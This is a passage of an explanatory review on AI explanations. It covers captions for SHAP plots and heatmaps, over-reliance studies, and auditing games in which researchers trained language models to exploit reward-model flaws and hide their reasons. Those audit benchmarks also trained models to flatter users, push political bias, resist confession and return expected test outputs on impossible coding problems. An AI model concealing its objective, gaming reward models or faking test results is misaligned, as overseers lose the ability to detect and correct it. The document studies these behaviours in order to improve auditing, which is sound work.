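Its ratings of ease are still informative, because readers found GPT-3.5's text easy to understand even when they had drawn the wrong conclusion from it. When they predicted the wrong label for a news item, they rated the text an average of 5.10 out of 7 for ease of understanding, compared with 4.08 for the heatmap. An auditor who misread a caption but found it easy would have no reason to look again.

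### Recognising what a number means

The comparisons so far changed both format and content, because GPT's text left out some of the display's information and added some of its own. Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, made a cleaner comparison by presenting the same numbers as a chart or as a list of sentences. They studied explanations of QCancer, a tool that estimates a patient's risk of cancer, and tested 94 members of the public and 69 medical students with descriptions of fictitious patients.

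The numbers came from Occlusion-1, which sets one feature to a healthy baseline value, leaves the others unchanged and records how much the prediction changes. One invented patient, a 65-year-old heavy smoker who has trouble swallowing, has an estimated risk of 31.9%. Without the trouble swallowing, the estimate would fall by 30.8 percentage points. The chart shows this drop as a bar, and the text version describes it in a sentence.

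Members of the public rated their understanding at 6.55 out of 10 with the text and 5.49 with the chart, a significant difference. Medical students gave almost the same ratings for both, 6.73 with the text and 6.81 with the chart. Each person saw only one of these two formats, along with SHAP charts for comparison, so the groups may have differed in other ways. But the pattern fits the idea that sentences mostly reassure readers who are uncomfortable with charts. Auditors are probably more like the students in this respect.

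After each explanation, participants turned to a new page and chose which of four descriptions correctly defined the percentages they had just seen. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The study's estimates correspond to success rates of about 24% for the public and 39% for the students with Occlusion-1, and about 32% for the public and 24% for the students with SHAP. Only the students' result with Occlusion-1 was reliably better than guessing.

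This is discouraging for caption writers because a sentence above every Occlusion-1 chart or list already explained that the percentage was the change in risk if the feature took its baseline value. Many readers either had not read that sentence or had not absorbed it. They were much better at finding the most important feature, which they could do by picking the largest number without knowing what it meant. Among the public, 72% got this right for at least three of four patients, as did 86% of the students.

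The six effects listed for the smoker add up to 108 percentage points, but the total risk is 31.9%. Each effect is still correct, because each comes from changing one feature on its own. One of the wrong definitions in the test described the percentages as portions of the total risk, and a reader who believed it could not make sense of the list.

Rago and colleagues combined the chart and text groups when they analysed the definition test, so their result does not show whether the text version helped people recognise the definition. They also acknowledge that the test may have been too hard. The four descriptions were abstract, and someone who failed to recognise a definition might still have been able to say what would happen if the patient could swallow normally.

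A correct warning may therefore not be enough in the loan applicant's caption. Readers could see its last sentence, about the income bar and a raise, and still learn nothing from it.

### Comprehension with text and display together

In 2021, Maxwell Szymanski and colleagues compared visual and textual explanations among lay people and experts. According to Rago and colleagues, lay people preferred the visual explanations but misinterpreted them more often than the textual ones. When Szymanski's team combined the two, lay people understood the combination better than the visual explanation alone. This is encouraging evidence for putting text beside a display, but the study predates the current generation of language models, so it does not cover their typical mistakes or their tendency to add outside knowledge.

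Xuan and colleagues tested their chatbot, which explains a display's limits and then supplies a more suitable display. These explanations are closer to the warnings in a good caption. Participants studied either a SHAP plot or a curve of how the output for one applicant changes with a single feature. The questions covered what the display showed and whether people could recognise a conclusion it did not support.

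The chatbot significantly improved people's recognition of unsupported conclusions for both kinds of display, but they did not find the displays significantly easier to understand. Ratings of ease alone would therefore have missed the benefit.

A fixed caption under a plot may help readers less than a chatbot that answers each reader's question. Readers see the caption before they have made the mistake it is meant to prevent, when they have no particular reason to pay attention to it.

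*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* tested free-text rationales by GPT-4o, which, unlike captions, did not describe a display. They made no significant difference to how accurately 320 people judged students' results or other people's incomes.

### The results compared

The table separates text beside a display from text in place of one, and correct answers from ratings.

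| Study | Readers | Text and display | Measured comprehension | Perceived understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truss and colleagues | 128 online participants | Beside | Not tested | Rose from 3.61 to 3.96 out of 5 |
| *ContextualSHAP* | 5 lay people, 2 doctors | Beside | Not tested | Rose from 1.55 to 3.28 (lay) and 3.25 to 4.20 (doctors) out of 5 |
| Pourghasem | 9 non-experts, 3 experts | Beside | Not tested | Most responses favoured text and plots together |
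| Xuan and colleagues | 316 online participants | Beside, with a chatbot and further displays | Better at recognising unsupported conclusions | No significant difference in ease |
| Szymanski and colleagues (2021) | Lay people and experts | Both | Lay people did better with text, and with both, than with visuals alone | Lay people preferred visuals to text |
| Martens and colleagues | 68 lay people | In place | Better on two of three questions | 79.0% preferred stories for ease |
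| Feldhus and colleagues | 10 people trained in computational linguistics | In place | Better on film reviews, slightly worse on news | Easier on both |
| Rago and colleagues | 94 members of the public, 69 medical students | In place | Chart and text not compared; definitions mostly near chance | Higher with text for the public, about equal for students |

Readers mostly feel they understand more when they are given text, with or without the display. When comprehension is measured, text helps most if it contains the answer, as with the summaries of credit assessments. It helps less, or not at all, when readers have to reason further, as they did with four news topics. Captions are therefore more likely to help customers, who mainly want to know the reasons for a decision, than auditors, who more often have to go beyond the text.

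None of the studies in the table tested what a bank most needs to know, which is whether readers answer more questions correctly when a language model's caption is added to an otherwise unchanged SHAP plot or heatmap. The 2021 study makes a gain for lay readers likely, at least if the captions are accurate, but the size of that gain is unknown. The 50-point difference between stories and plots is a poor guide, because readers who have both can use whichever suits the question, but they can also read the caption and ignore the plot.

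### Professional auditors

No published experiment appears to have tested captions on attribution displays with professional auditors, model validators or regulators. Some studies with "audit" in the title address other questions. In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026), the auditor is a language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, which received evidence about the inner workings of a second model on 60 passages about AI policy. In *WeAudit* (2025), 45 people looked for harmful behaviour in generative AI over three weeks and ten industry practitioners reviewed their reports, but the study did not test captions on attribution displays.

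The nearest substitute is the 36 data scientists whom Martens and colleagues surveyed. These participants saw each story with its SHAP plot and values, and rated the stories for their own use and then for a general audience.

| Agreed that the stories | For their own use | For a general audience |
|---|---|---|
| Were easy to interpret | 61.1% | 91.7% |
| Gave more confidence in understanding the prediction | 38.9% | 91.7% |
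| Led to understanding more quickly | 44.4% | 88.9% |
| Were something they would like to use | 61.1% | 83.3% |

Most of the data scientists did not feel that the stories made them more confident or faster, though they expected both benefits for other people. Those expectations are not evidence about other people, but the data scientists' own experience agrees with the medical students' indifference between chart and text. Readers who can already interpret a display seem to gain less from a written explanation of it.

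Captions may still be useful to auditors. Even a model validator who knows SHAP well may need a reminder of what the red bars mean, and an internal auditor with a background in accounting may be closer to the lay readers than to the data scientists. The studies asked about understanding a single case, while an auditor may have hundreds of plots to review. A caption that saved ten seconds on each could be worthwhile even if it did not improve comprehension, as long as it did not make the auditor less careful.

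One of the data scientists suggested another benefit, which is that checking a story against the numbers is easier than writing it from scratch. Auditors have to write up their findings, so they could use a caption as the first draft of a paragraph in the report. None of these studies measured how long the checking takes or how many of the draft's errors remain afterward. A bank could measure both by giving its validators captions with a few planted mistakes, timing their edits, and comparing the finished paragraphs with the plots.

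## When captions make readers trust a wrong model

A caption that makes readers trust every output a little more will lead them to reject fewer correct outputs and accept more wrong ones. If the model is mostly accurate, their overall results will improve. But accepting wrong outputs, which researchers call over-reliance, does the most damage in an audit, where the purpose is to find the model's mistakes.

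Suppose an auditor reviews 100 decisions by a loan model, 80 right and 20 wrong, and has to judge which are right. The table compares showing the auditor no caption with showing each of two invented captions.

| | Agrees with correct decisions | Agrees with wrong decisions | Right verdicts | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No caption | 56 of 80 (70%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 68 | 12 |
| Caption that raises trust in everything | 64 of 80 (80%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 74 | 10 |
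| Caption that helps tell right from wrong | 60 of 80 (75%) | 6 of 20 (30%) | 74 | 14 |

The two captions would score the same in a study that reported only accuracy. They differ in the gap between how often readers agree with the model's correct decisions and how often they agree with its wrong ones. That gap is 30 percentage points without a caption, 30 with the trust-raising caption, and 45 with the other.

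The trust-raising caption improves accuracy only because the model is usually right. But auditors often pick out suspicious cases, and if half of the 100 decisions were wrong, the auditor would reach 65 correct verdicts with or without the caption.

### Doctors reading chest X-rays

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) tested text and heatmaps on 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each examined 80 X-rays. For every X-ray, an AI system suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant rated it as not present, maybe present or definitely present.

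Participants saw 20 X-rays in each of four conditions, in random order: the suggestion alone, with a GradCAM heatmap, with a written explanation, or with both. They believed each condition used a different AI model, but all four used the same image classifier. Three radiologists had judged the suggestions beforehand, and the researchers selected cases so that 70% of the suggestions were correct. The radiologists also rated how much correct medical information each explanation contained.

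Across all cases, accuracy did not differ significantly between the conditions. But when the suggestion was wrong, participants were 7.3 percentage points less accurate with text alone than with text and a heatmap, and 6.2 points less accurate than with a heatmap alone. They agreed with 67.3% of all suggestions that came with text alone, compared with an average of 63.8% for the other explanations. This extra agreement helped when a correct suggestion had a poor explanation, where participants were 6.6 points more accurate with text than with a heatmap.

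Explanations were most useful when their quality matched the correctness of the suggestion. A good explanation supported a correct suggestion, and a poor one could reveal that a suggestion was wrong. In these cases, text combined with a heatmap did best, with accuracy 6.3 points higher than with no explanation and 7.1 points higher than with text alone. Text did worst when a wrong suggestion came with a fairly accurate explanation. Participants were then 10.1 points more likely to agree with the suggestion than if they had no explanation. An auditor who doesn't yet know whether an output is right can't tell which of these cases applies.

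Participants still ranked text best on average, at 1.85 out of 4, compared with 2.05 for the combination, although slightly more people put the combination first (40.0% against 38.9%). Heatmaps alone came last, at 3.11. Participants also guessed that the AI with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the AI with text, when the two were equally accurate.

Some of the differences were no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, but the advantage of the combination in matched cases remained significant. The 7.3-point difference is best treated as a plausible estimate that needs to be replicated.

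A bigger obstacle to applying the result to captions is that the text was a free-text rationale and did not describe the heatmap. A model trained on sentences from radiology reports generated it from the X-ray and the suggested finding, so it could mention the size or severity of a shadow, which no heatmap shows. Such a text gives medical reasons to accept the suggestion. A caption such as "The heatmap is brightest over the lower left lung" gives much weaker support and may cause less over-reliance.

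The benefit of adding the heatmap may not carry over to captions either. If a rationale and a heatmap contradict each other, for instance by pointing to different lungs, the mismatch would warn a doctor that something is wrong. An accurate caption can't provide this warning because it always matches its heatmap.

### The same scores as text or as a chart

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) tested something closer to a real caption. Participants predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. They made a first choice, saw an AI prediction and its explanation, and then made a final choice. The explanation showed the importance of each input feature as shading in the data table, as a bar chart or as text. The analysis covered 283 people, including a group that saw no explanation. The AI's predictions were correct for 73%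 of the students.

The useful cases are the ones where the AI disagreed with a person's first choice, because switching to the AI's answer shows trust in it.

| Readers and format | Switched when the AI was right | Switched when the AI was wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI experience, text | 76.7% | 73.3% | 3.4 points |
| AI experience, text | 51.1% | 36.9% | 14.2 points |
| AI experience, bar chart | 53.0% | 59.0% | −6.0 points |

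Inexperienced readers of the text followed the AI about three times in four, whether or not it was right. This is the clearest sign that text made from a display's own scores can cause over-reliance. Experienced readers were more sceptical, and they did better with text than with the bar chart, so text isn't always the riskier format. Auditors are probably more like the experienced readers. However, these comparisons were exploratory, and the researchers did not test whether the subgroup differences could be due to chance.

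The study also suggests that many people never read the explanation. As an attention test, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer in one explanation, and 87% of participants missed it. In that case, the AI's prediction had matched every participant's first choice. In general, people spent only about half as long on the final choice when the AI agreed with them. An auditor who already believes a wrong output may therefore skip the caption that could have raised a doubt.

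### Plain wording and apparent competence

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* gives a bank little reason to expect that captions in a neutral tone will prevent over-reliance. Participants in that experiment saw a prediction either alone or with a GPT-4o rationale in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The rationales made no significant difference to accuracy. In each of the four conditions, 40 people judged students' results and 40 judged incomes.

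People followed the AI more often with neutral rationales than with the prediction alone. Persuasive rationales also increased reliance, but the increase was just short of statistical significance. Reliance dropped again with rationales written to be extremely persuasive, perhaps because readers found the exaggeration unconvincing. In an exploratory analysis, rationales increased reliance on incorrect predictions as much as on correct ones, and sometimes more.

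Participants learned the right answer after every decision, which should have made them more careful. Auditors seldom get such quick feedback. But the rationales appeared without a display, so the result may not hold for a neutral caption under a plot.

Readers can also recognise that an answer is wrong and still think too highly of the system. In *The Illusion of Competence*, Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024) asked 160 people to rate systems that answer questions about images. For half of the items, the system received the image in greyscale while participants saw it in colour. The researchers used only questions that the system answered correctly in colour and incorrectly in greyscale. When asked what season a picture showed, one system answered "fall" and explained that the trees were green and the grass was dry, although the image it received had no colour.

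Half of the participants saw only the answers, and half also saw the explanations. For greyscale items, average ratings of the systems' ability to recognise colours ranged from 1.69 to 1.84 out of 5 without explanations and from 1.93 to 2.36 with them. Ratings for shapes, materials, scenes and overall competence rose too. The higher ratings for colour cannot be fair, though those for shapes may be, since an explanation can show that a system recognised a cylinder.

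All of these ratings stayed low, so the explanations did not persuade most people that the wrong answers were right, but they did make the cause harder to find. An auditor has to report both that a model is faulty and what the fault is, and a fluent explanation can draw their attention away from the fault.

### Agreement with right and wrong advice

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) measured agreement with correct and incorrect advice separately, which the loan example shows is necessary. In the study, 240 participants judged whether used-car prices were reasonable, with advice from GPT-5.1 that was correct for 75% of the cars. Every group saw an overall verdict. Some groups also saw written reasons, separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications, or both.

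| Shown with the overall verdict | Agreed with correct advice | Agreed with wrong advice | Gap | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 67.8% | 56.3% | 11.5 points | 61.8% |
| Separate verdicts | 72.1% | 63.8% | 8.3 points | 63.1% |
| Reasons | 71.8% | 60.0% | 11.8 points | 63.9% |
| Separate verdicts, each with reasons | 77.4% | 64.6% | 12.8 points | 66.9% |

Each addition made people agree more with both correct and incorrect advice, and the gap between the two hardly changed. Across the groups, written reasons led to a small but significant increase in correct decisions, mostly because the advice was usually correct. Accepting every verdict would have caught no errors, but it would have been right 75% of the time, more often than any of the four groups.

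### Does more trust mean better understanding?

People who understand a good model better should trust it more, so a rise in trust is not always over-reliance. Truss and colleagues support this argument with a mediation analysis, which divides an effect into a part that goes along with changes in another measurement and a part that does not. Their captions raised ratings of both understanding and trust, and 0.24 points of the 0.26-point rise in trust went along with the rise in perceived understanding.

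This analysis cannot settle the matter because it compares two ratings, and an illusion of understanding or simply liking the text could raise both. Better understanding also does not always increase trust, as the loan model that favoured men showed.

To test whether captions improve judgement, researchers would show people correct and incorrect outputs, with and without captions, and record which ones they accept. If captions improve understanding in a way that matters for an audit, the gap between how often people accept correct and incorrect outputs should widen, and scores on questions with known answers should rise. If acceptance of correct and incorrect outputs rises equally, the captions have increased trust without improving judgement.

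Mishra and colleagues found no significant difference between correct and incorrect advice in how reasons affected agreement. But each person saw only four cars with incorrect advice, so the experiment could have missed a modest improvement. A test with auditors should include more wrong outputs, perhaps half of the total, without telling participants how many.

### Keeping the display in view

The chest X-ray study somewhat supports always showing the display with its caption, because participants took about 43 seconds per case whether they saw text with heatmaps or text alone.

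In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, explanations picked out relevant parts of the evidence and described how they affected the AI's verdict. People who read these explanations did not accept more wrong verdicts than people without them. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which appears to describe the same experiment, quotes a participant who said the explanations sometimes helped them "spot errors in the AI's logic". The lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the explanations were harmless, but it suggests that text which directs readers to evidence may be safer than text which replaces it.

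In the used-car experiment, showing people the separate verdicts made them more likely to follow the advice when the verdicts agreed, even though the advice was no more likely to be correct. It made no difference when the verdicts disagreed. Readers may likewise treat agreement between a caption and its plot as confirmation from two sources, although both come from the same numbers. The display should still stay in view, because readers need it to notice a caption with the wrong sign.

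### Stating uncertainty

One group in the fact-checking experiment read explanations of how certain the AI was and why. These readers relied on wrong verdicts about as often as the other participants, and some found the explanations contradictory and confusing.

Other results are more favourable. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* cites an earlier experiment in which people made better decisions when they were given information about uncertainty as well as a prediction. It also cites a 2025 comparison by Bo and colleagues, in which permanent disclaimers tended to help people rely on language models appropriately. In a caption, a short numerical statement is probably better than a paragraph about uncertainty. If the bank approves applicants above 0.50, the caption could say that this applicant's score of 0.56 is only 0.06 above the cut-off, which readers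 can check themselves.

### Giving reasons against the output

*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) provides the best evidence for any of these remedies. Laypeople answered science questions and doctors made diagnoses, both groups with advice from a simulated AI. After each of 30 decisions, participants learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower.

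In one version, when participants' trust was above 8, they also saw one or two reasons, written by GPT-4o, why the AI's answer might be wrong. At those times, the reasons reduced over-reliance by 10% to 23% and improved final accuracy by 8% to 20%. Showing reasons with every answer helped less. With an overconfident AI, highly trusting people who always saw such reasons did worse than people who never saw them. A standard paragraph of objections under all 50 plots in an audit could soon lose its effect.

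Another disadvantage of putting a language model's reasons in a caption is that they usually come from outside the display, so an auditor can't check them there. Many SHAP plots already contain evidence on both sides. The loan applicant's caption, for instance, gives one effect in each direction, and an auditor can check both. It is unknown whether a caption like this reduces over-reliance as well as GPT-4o's reasons did.

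### Checking a claim before going on

Srinivasan and Thomason also tried making highly trusting participants wait 10 seconds before their final decision. On the science questions, this improved accuracy and reduced inappropriate reliance. Telling distrustful participants that the AI was "thinking" for 10 seconds did not help, so the benefit probably came from time to consider the advice rather than from the delay itself.

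Spillner and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, in which designs that forced people to think reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, although people liked those designs less. One design had people decide before they saw the AI's answer. This can have a drawback. In Spillner and colleagues' own study, people who had spent longer on their first choice were less likely to change it, so some may have kept a wrong answer when the AI had the right one.

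None of these experiments asked readers to verify a claim in a caption, but an audit tool could easily do so. It could hide the next plot until the auditor clicks the bar that raised the output most. The caption should not give the answer, or the auditor could pass the check without looking at the plot.

Comparing the caption with the display would make auditors read the display and could expose a faulty caption. It would not reveal a wrong output, because the caption and display can both accurately describe a bad decision. To find wrong outputs, auditors need the true outcomes or further tests on the model.

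Checking every plot could also become routine. Srinivasan and Thomason could not reliably infer excessive trust from people's behaviour, so a tool would have to ask auditors to rate their trust occasionally or place the checks at random.

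## Whether feature descriptions help in an audit

An auditor looking for a hidden fault in a chat model may have a million learned features to choose from and no idea which ones matter, whereas someone reading a waterfall plot has only one display to interpret. Depending on their quality, feature descriptions could lead the auditor to the right dashboard or waste days of the auditor's time. To measure how much they help or hurt, researchers need a model with a fault that they know about and the auditors don't.

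In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden behaviour, and investigators who know nothing about that training try to find the behaviour with a given set of tools. The organisers then compare the investigators' answers with the actual behaviour.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

In 2025, Anthropic published the best-known auditing game with human players in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues. The game concerns reward models, which imitate human judgement and score a chat model's answers during training. The researchers invented 52 flaws in reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate, and generated documents that presented the flaws as research findings. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on these documents, then trained it to exploit 47 of the flaws and to conceal its reason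 for doing so. The model also began to exploit the other five, which suggests that it had learned a general objective rather than 47 separate habits.

Four teams investigated it. The times run until a team discovered the documents about the flaws, which made up 0.01% of the pretraining data.

| Team | Access | Found the objective | Hours | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model weights, training data, SAEs | Yes | 1.5 | 1.5 |
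| 2 | Model weights, training data, SAEs | Yes | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Model weights and training data, no SAEs | Yes | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Queries to the model only | No | 14+ | 70+ |

Team 1 was a single researcher, who gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors." The researcher went through almost 200 features active on the full stop before reaching one about flaws in reward models. Looking at the features active on the word "behaviors" would have turned it up much sooner.

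Team 2 started by chatting with the model and listing its oddities. It found a feature that was active when an answer suddenly changed course, for instance to recommend a film, and then studied features with similar directions. After several more steps, the team put the oddities it had found into one prompt. The eighth most active feature on that prompt was about flaws in reward models.

In both cases, the activating texts revealed the objective. These were passages from the training data, shaded where the feature was active, and some came from the invented documents. The account of the two searches does not attribute any step to a written description.

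Team 3 succeeded without using SAEs. It started the model's answers with a line about what not to mention, and some continuations referred to reward models and an Oxford study. The team was about to search the training data for those terms when a search for an invented person's name found the same documents.

### Why the game cannot isolate the descriptions

No team used the dashboards without the descriptions, so the game cannot show what descriptions add. It also provides little evidence of what SAEs add. Team 3 finished sooner without SAEs than Team 2 did with them. Team 4 also had no SAEs, but it lacked the training data and the weights too, and its members came from outside Anthropic.

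Team 1's time of 90 minutes is also misleading, because it is the time of the fastest member of a larger group. The organisers had planned only one team with SAEs, but a researcher in New York solved the game before most of the Californian members were awake. The organisers then made that researcher Team 1 and the others Team 2.

Marks and colleagues later found that Team 1 might not have needed the model. They used Team 1's sentence as the query in a semantic search, which ranks documents by similarity of meaning, and one of the invented documents came 20th. The search failed when the query was a recipe with unexplained chocolate in it, because it returned more recipes, but SAE features still pointed to reward models. In Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), the researchers accept that their work does not show whether interpretability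 helps audits in practice.

### Repeating the game with AI agents

People cannot repeat an auditing game once they know the answer, so recent studies use AI agents as auditors. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and submitted ten guesses per run. A run succeeded if any guess was correct.

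The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone. The best addition, which had another model write many varied passages for the target model to continue, raised the success rate to 58.0%. SAEs gave little benefit overall. On the models with the stronger training against confession, the agent did slightly worse on average with tools that read or alter a model's internal activity than with conversation alone.

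SAEs did help in one case, a model that was sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. The agent detected this in 1 of 16 runs by conversation and in 8 with SAEs. Other tools did better, succeeding in up to 15 runs. The SAE features concerned AI governance and criticism of government.

The auditing agent did not always make good use of a correct description. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test results. The SAE tool surfaced a feature described as "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", which was a good clue, but the agent then asked generic questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. Because of this gap, a high detection score for a description does not guarantee that an auditor will know how to use it.

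### Turning internal activity into text

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) do away with the dashboard. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, make an NLA from two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, takes the model's internal activity at one token and writes a short text about it. The second, the reconstructor, gets only that text and tries to recover the activity. Training rewards the verbaliser for texts that make the reconstruction more accurate. The researchers measure this by the fraction of variance explained:

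$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

Here *h* is the original activity, *ĥ* is the reconstruction and *h̄* is the average activity. A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 means it is perfect. The NLAs in the study reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This formula doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. To keep it readable, the researchers first train both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, then penalise the verbaliser for drifting too far from normal language.

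They tested NLAs on the model from the human game, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditing agent. The benefit depended on what else the agent had:

| Training data available to the agent | Effect of adding an NLA |
|---|---|
| None | Agents could find the root cause, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed |
| Pretraining data only | No benefit, because searching for "reward model" quickly led to the documents |
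| All training data | More agents found the root cause |

SAEs did not reliably help under any of these conditions, but they were at a disadvantage because the researchers trained them on general text without the invented documents. So they had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for flaws in reward models. The researchers also trained the NLA on general text, but it started as a copy of the audited model and retained what that model had learned. This advantage is fair because an auditor with access to the weights could also start from a copy.

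Other choices make the result less certain. The researchers placed the NLA at a layer where earlier work had located a feature for flaws in reward models, and NLAs at a later layer did not mention reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports using a rubric that the researchers had extended to give more credit for evidence from inside the model. The change was reasonable, but it probably favoured agents with NLAs. NLAs mainly helped agents connect odd behaviours to a common cause, and did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that agents found.

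The texts also contain invented details. For a passage on Korean history, an NLA's text included a historical source that was not in the passage. Claims about general themes were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more reliable than isolated ones. More training did not noticeably reduce the share of false claims. An auditor can check claims about the input against the input itself, but cannot check claims about what the model was computing this way, and those usually matter more.

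An NLA text is in effect a caption without a display. A reader who doubts a feature description can look at the activating texts beside it, but an NLA text comes with nothing similar. Producing it also takes a lot of compute, since an NLA generates about 500 tokens for each token it explains. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

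People have used NLAs in at least one real audit. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's researchers investigated why an early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA's texts mentioned Russian long before the answer began, which led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples. They then found examples with the prompt translated into English but the answer left in the original language.

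The NLA may not have been essential to finding the cause. Karvonen and colleagues gave two older Claude models only a description of the behaviour and asked each model ten times for five possible causes. The true cause was among the first three suggestions in all 10 of one model's attempts and in 6 of the other's 10. Evidence from inside the audited model can still help an auditor decide which plausible cause to investigate first.

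### Predicting ordinary behaviour

Hidden behaviours planted by training may be unusually easy to detect with feature descriptions, because they can activate concepts that are absent from the prompt. For example, a recipe might activate a feature about reward models. Behaviour that nobody planted is often caused by something in the prompt, so the active concepts don't look out of place.

The August 2026 prompt-editing experiment by Karvonen and colleagues tested tools on this second kind of behaviour. An agent read a conversation with Gemma 3 27B and a proposed edit to the prompt, then estimated the probability that the edit would substantially change the model's behaviour. It could consult one tool up to five times. The SAE tool listed the 15 most active features at each chosen token, with their descriptions from Neuronpedia. The activation oracle answered questions the agent chose.

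The table gives the area under the ROC curve for 1,294 proposed edits. This area is the probability that the agent gave a higher estimate to a randomly chosen edit that mattered than to one that did not, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Tool | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
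| SAE features with descriptions | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any agent's predictions, and two clearly worsened Gemini's. More tool calls or more tokens per call did not help Claude either.

The agents did take the tools into account. With the NLA, Claude predicted more often that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that mattered and rose from 74% to 81% on those that did not.

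In one conversation, a user asked what goals streamers set on the video site Twitch, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which the user had not mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The NLA's texts were about famous streamers, and xQc is one, so the agent wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. It had answered correctly without the NLA. The texts described the topic well enough but left out the cause. Among 479 edits that changed the behaviour, the causal link appeared in the NLA's texts for only three.

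These results count against relying on feature descriptions to explain a particular answer, but they don't show that the descriptions were the problem. No agent received the features without descriptions, so the features may have lacked the necessary information. The agents also could not run experiments, whereas a real auditor with access to the model could edit the prompt and see whether the answer changed.

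### A detector that shows its descriptions

The October 2026 AI-text detector by Dugan and colleagues makes descriptions part of the audited system. It discards every learned feature whose description scores below a threshold, then adds up the remaining features' contributions to reach a verdict. Every contribution therefore has a description that passed a test, unlike in most models that auditors study.

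A user pastes in a text and sees the verdict beside a list of the most influential features. Each entry gives the description, its score, the feature's contribution to the verdict, and how often the feature occurred in human and AI training texts. The display highlights the words that activate the features, more darkly where activation is stronger. Pointing at an entry hides the highlights for the others.

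In a detector for academic peer reviews, one influential feature responds to the word "thorough", which activated it in 79,708 AI-written reviews and 9,606 human ones. An auditor might accept that as a habit of style. Another responds to double colons after bold headings, which occurred in 54,293 AI reviews and 11 human ones, and an auditor might reject it as an accident of formatting. It would be difficult to decide which features to accept from a heatmap alone.

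Dugan and colleagues tested the descriptions with AI models, not with users. They gave Gemini a description and asked it to rewrite a text to remove only that feature. For peer reviews, removing features that the detector treated as more important tended to affect its verdict more, with rank correlations of 0.69 to 0.81. For general texts, the correlations were 0.36 to 0.62.

The descriptions contain usable information, but some are too broad. In an informal check, about half matched their features almost perfectly, and the rest also covered words that did not activate the feature. A student accused of using AI might see the description "the word 'potential'" and not learn that the feature responds to that word only in certain phrases. A short list of the top features also leaves much out, because 50 to 116 features contribute to the average verdict on a peer review at a score threshold of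 0.7, depending on the detector version. It is unknown whether instructors or reviewers make better decisions with this interface.

### People and agents as auditors

Only the four-team game and Anthropic's own case studies involve human auditors. The rest of the evidence comes from AI agents and may not apply to people, for several reasons.

Agents can neglect a tool that a curious person might try. In the experiments by Sheshadri and colleagues, two-thirds of the runs that offered the plain text-completion tool ended without the agent using it. Agents also bring their own assumptions about where to look. In the NLA study, they did better with only the pretraining data than with all the training data, because when they had all of it they searched mainly in the later stages of training. A human team might make the same mistake, but it might also notice and divide up the work.

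People get tired, and they can't read descriptions of thousands of features in an afternoon. They may also trust a fluent description too readily, as some readers of captions do. Agents can be misled too, but the Gemini results show that the same text can harm one agent and barely affect another. When results differ that much between agents, there is little reason to assume that any one agent's results predict how people will do.

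Team 1 succeeded with SAEs and the agents failed, but this doesn't show that people use SAEs better, because Team 1's SAE was trained on data that included the invented documents. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, earlier agents also succeeded when they had an SAE trained on those documents.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have run the same audit with and without feature descriptions. A direct test would give auditors dashboards with the same activating texts and statistics under three conditions: no descriptions, descriptions, and descriptions with deliberate errors.

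The errors should be the kinds that language models make. For example, a feature for flaws in reward models might be given the description "academic research findings", which is too broad, or the description of a neighbouring feature. Some of the errors must affect features that matter to the audit, or none could mislead the auditors. All auditors should get the same warning that descriptions can be wrong.

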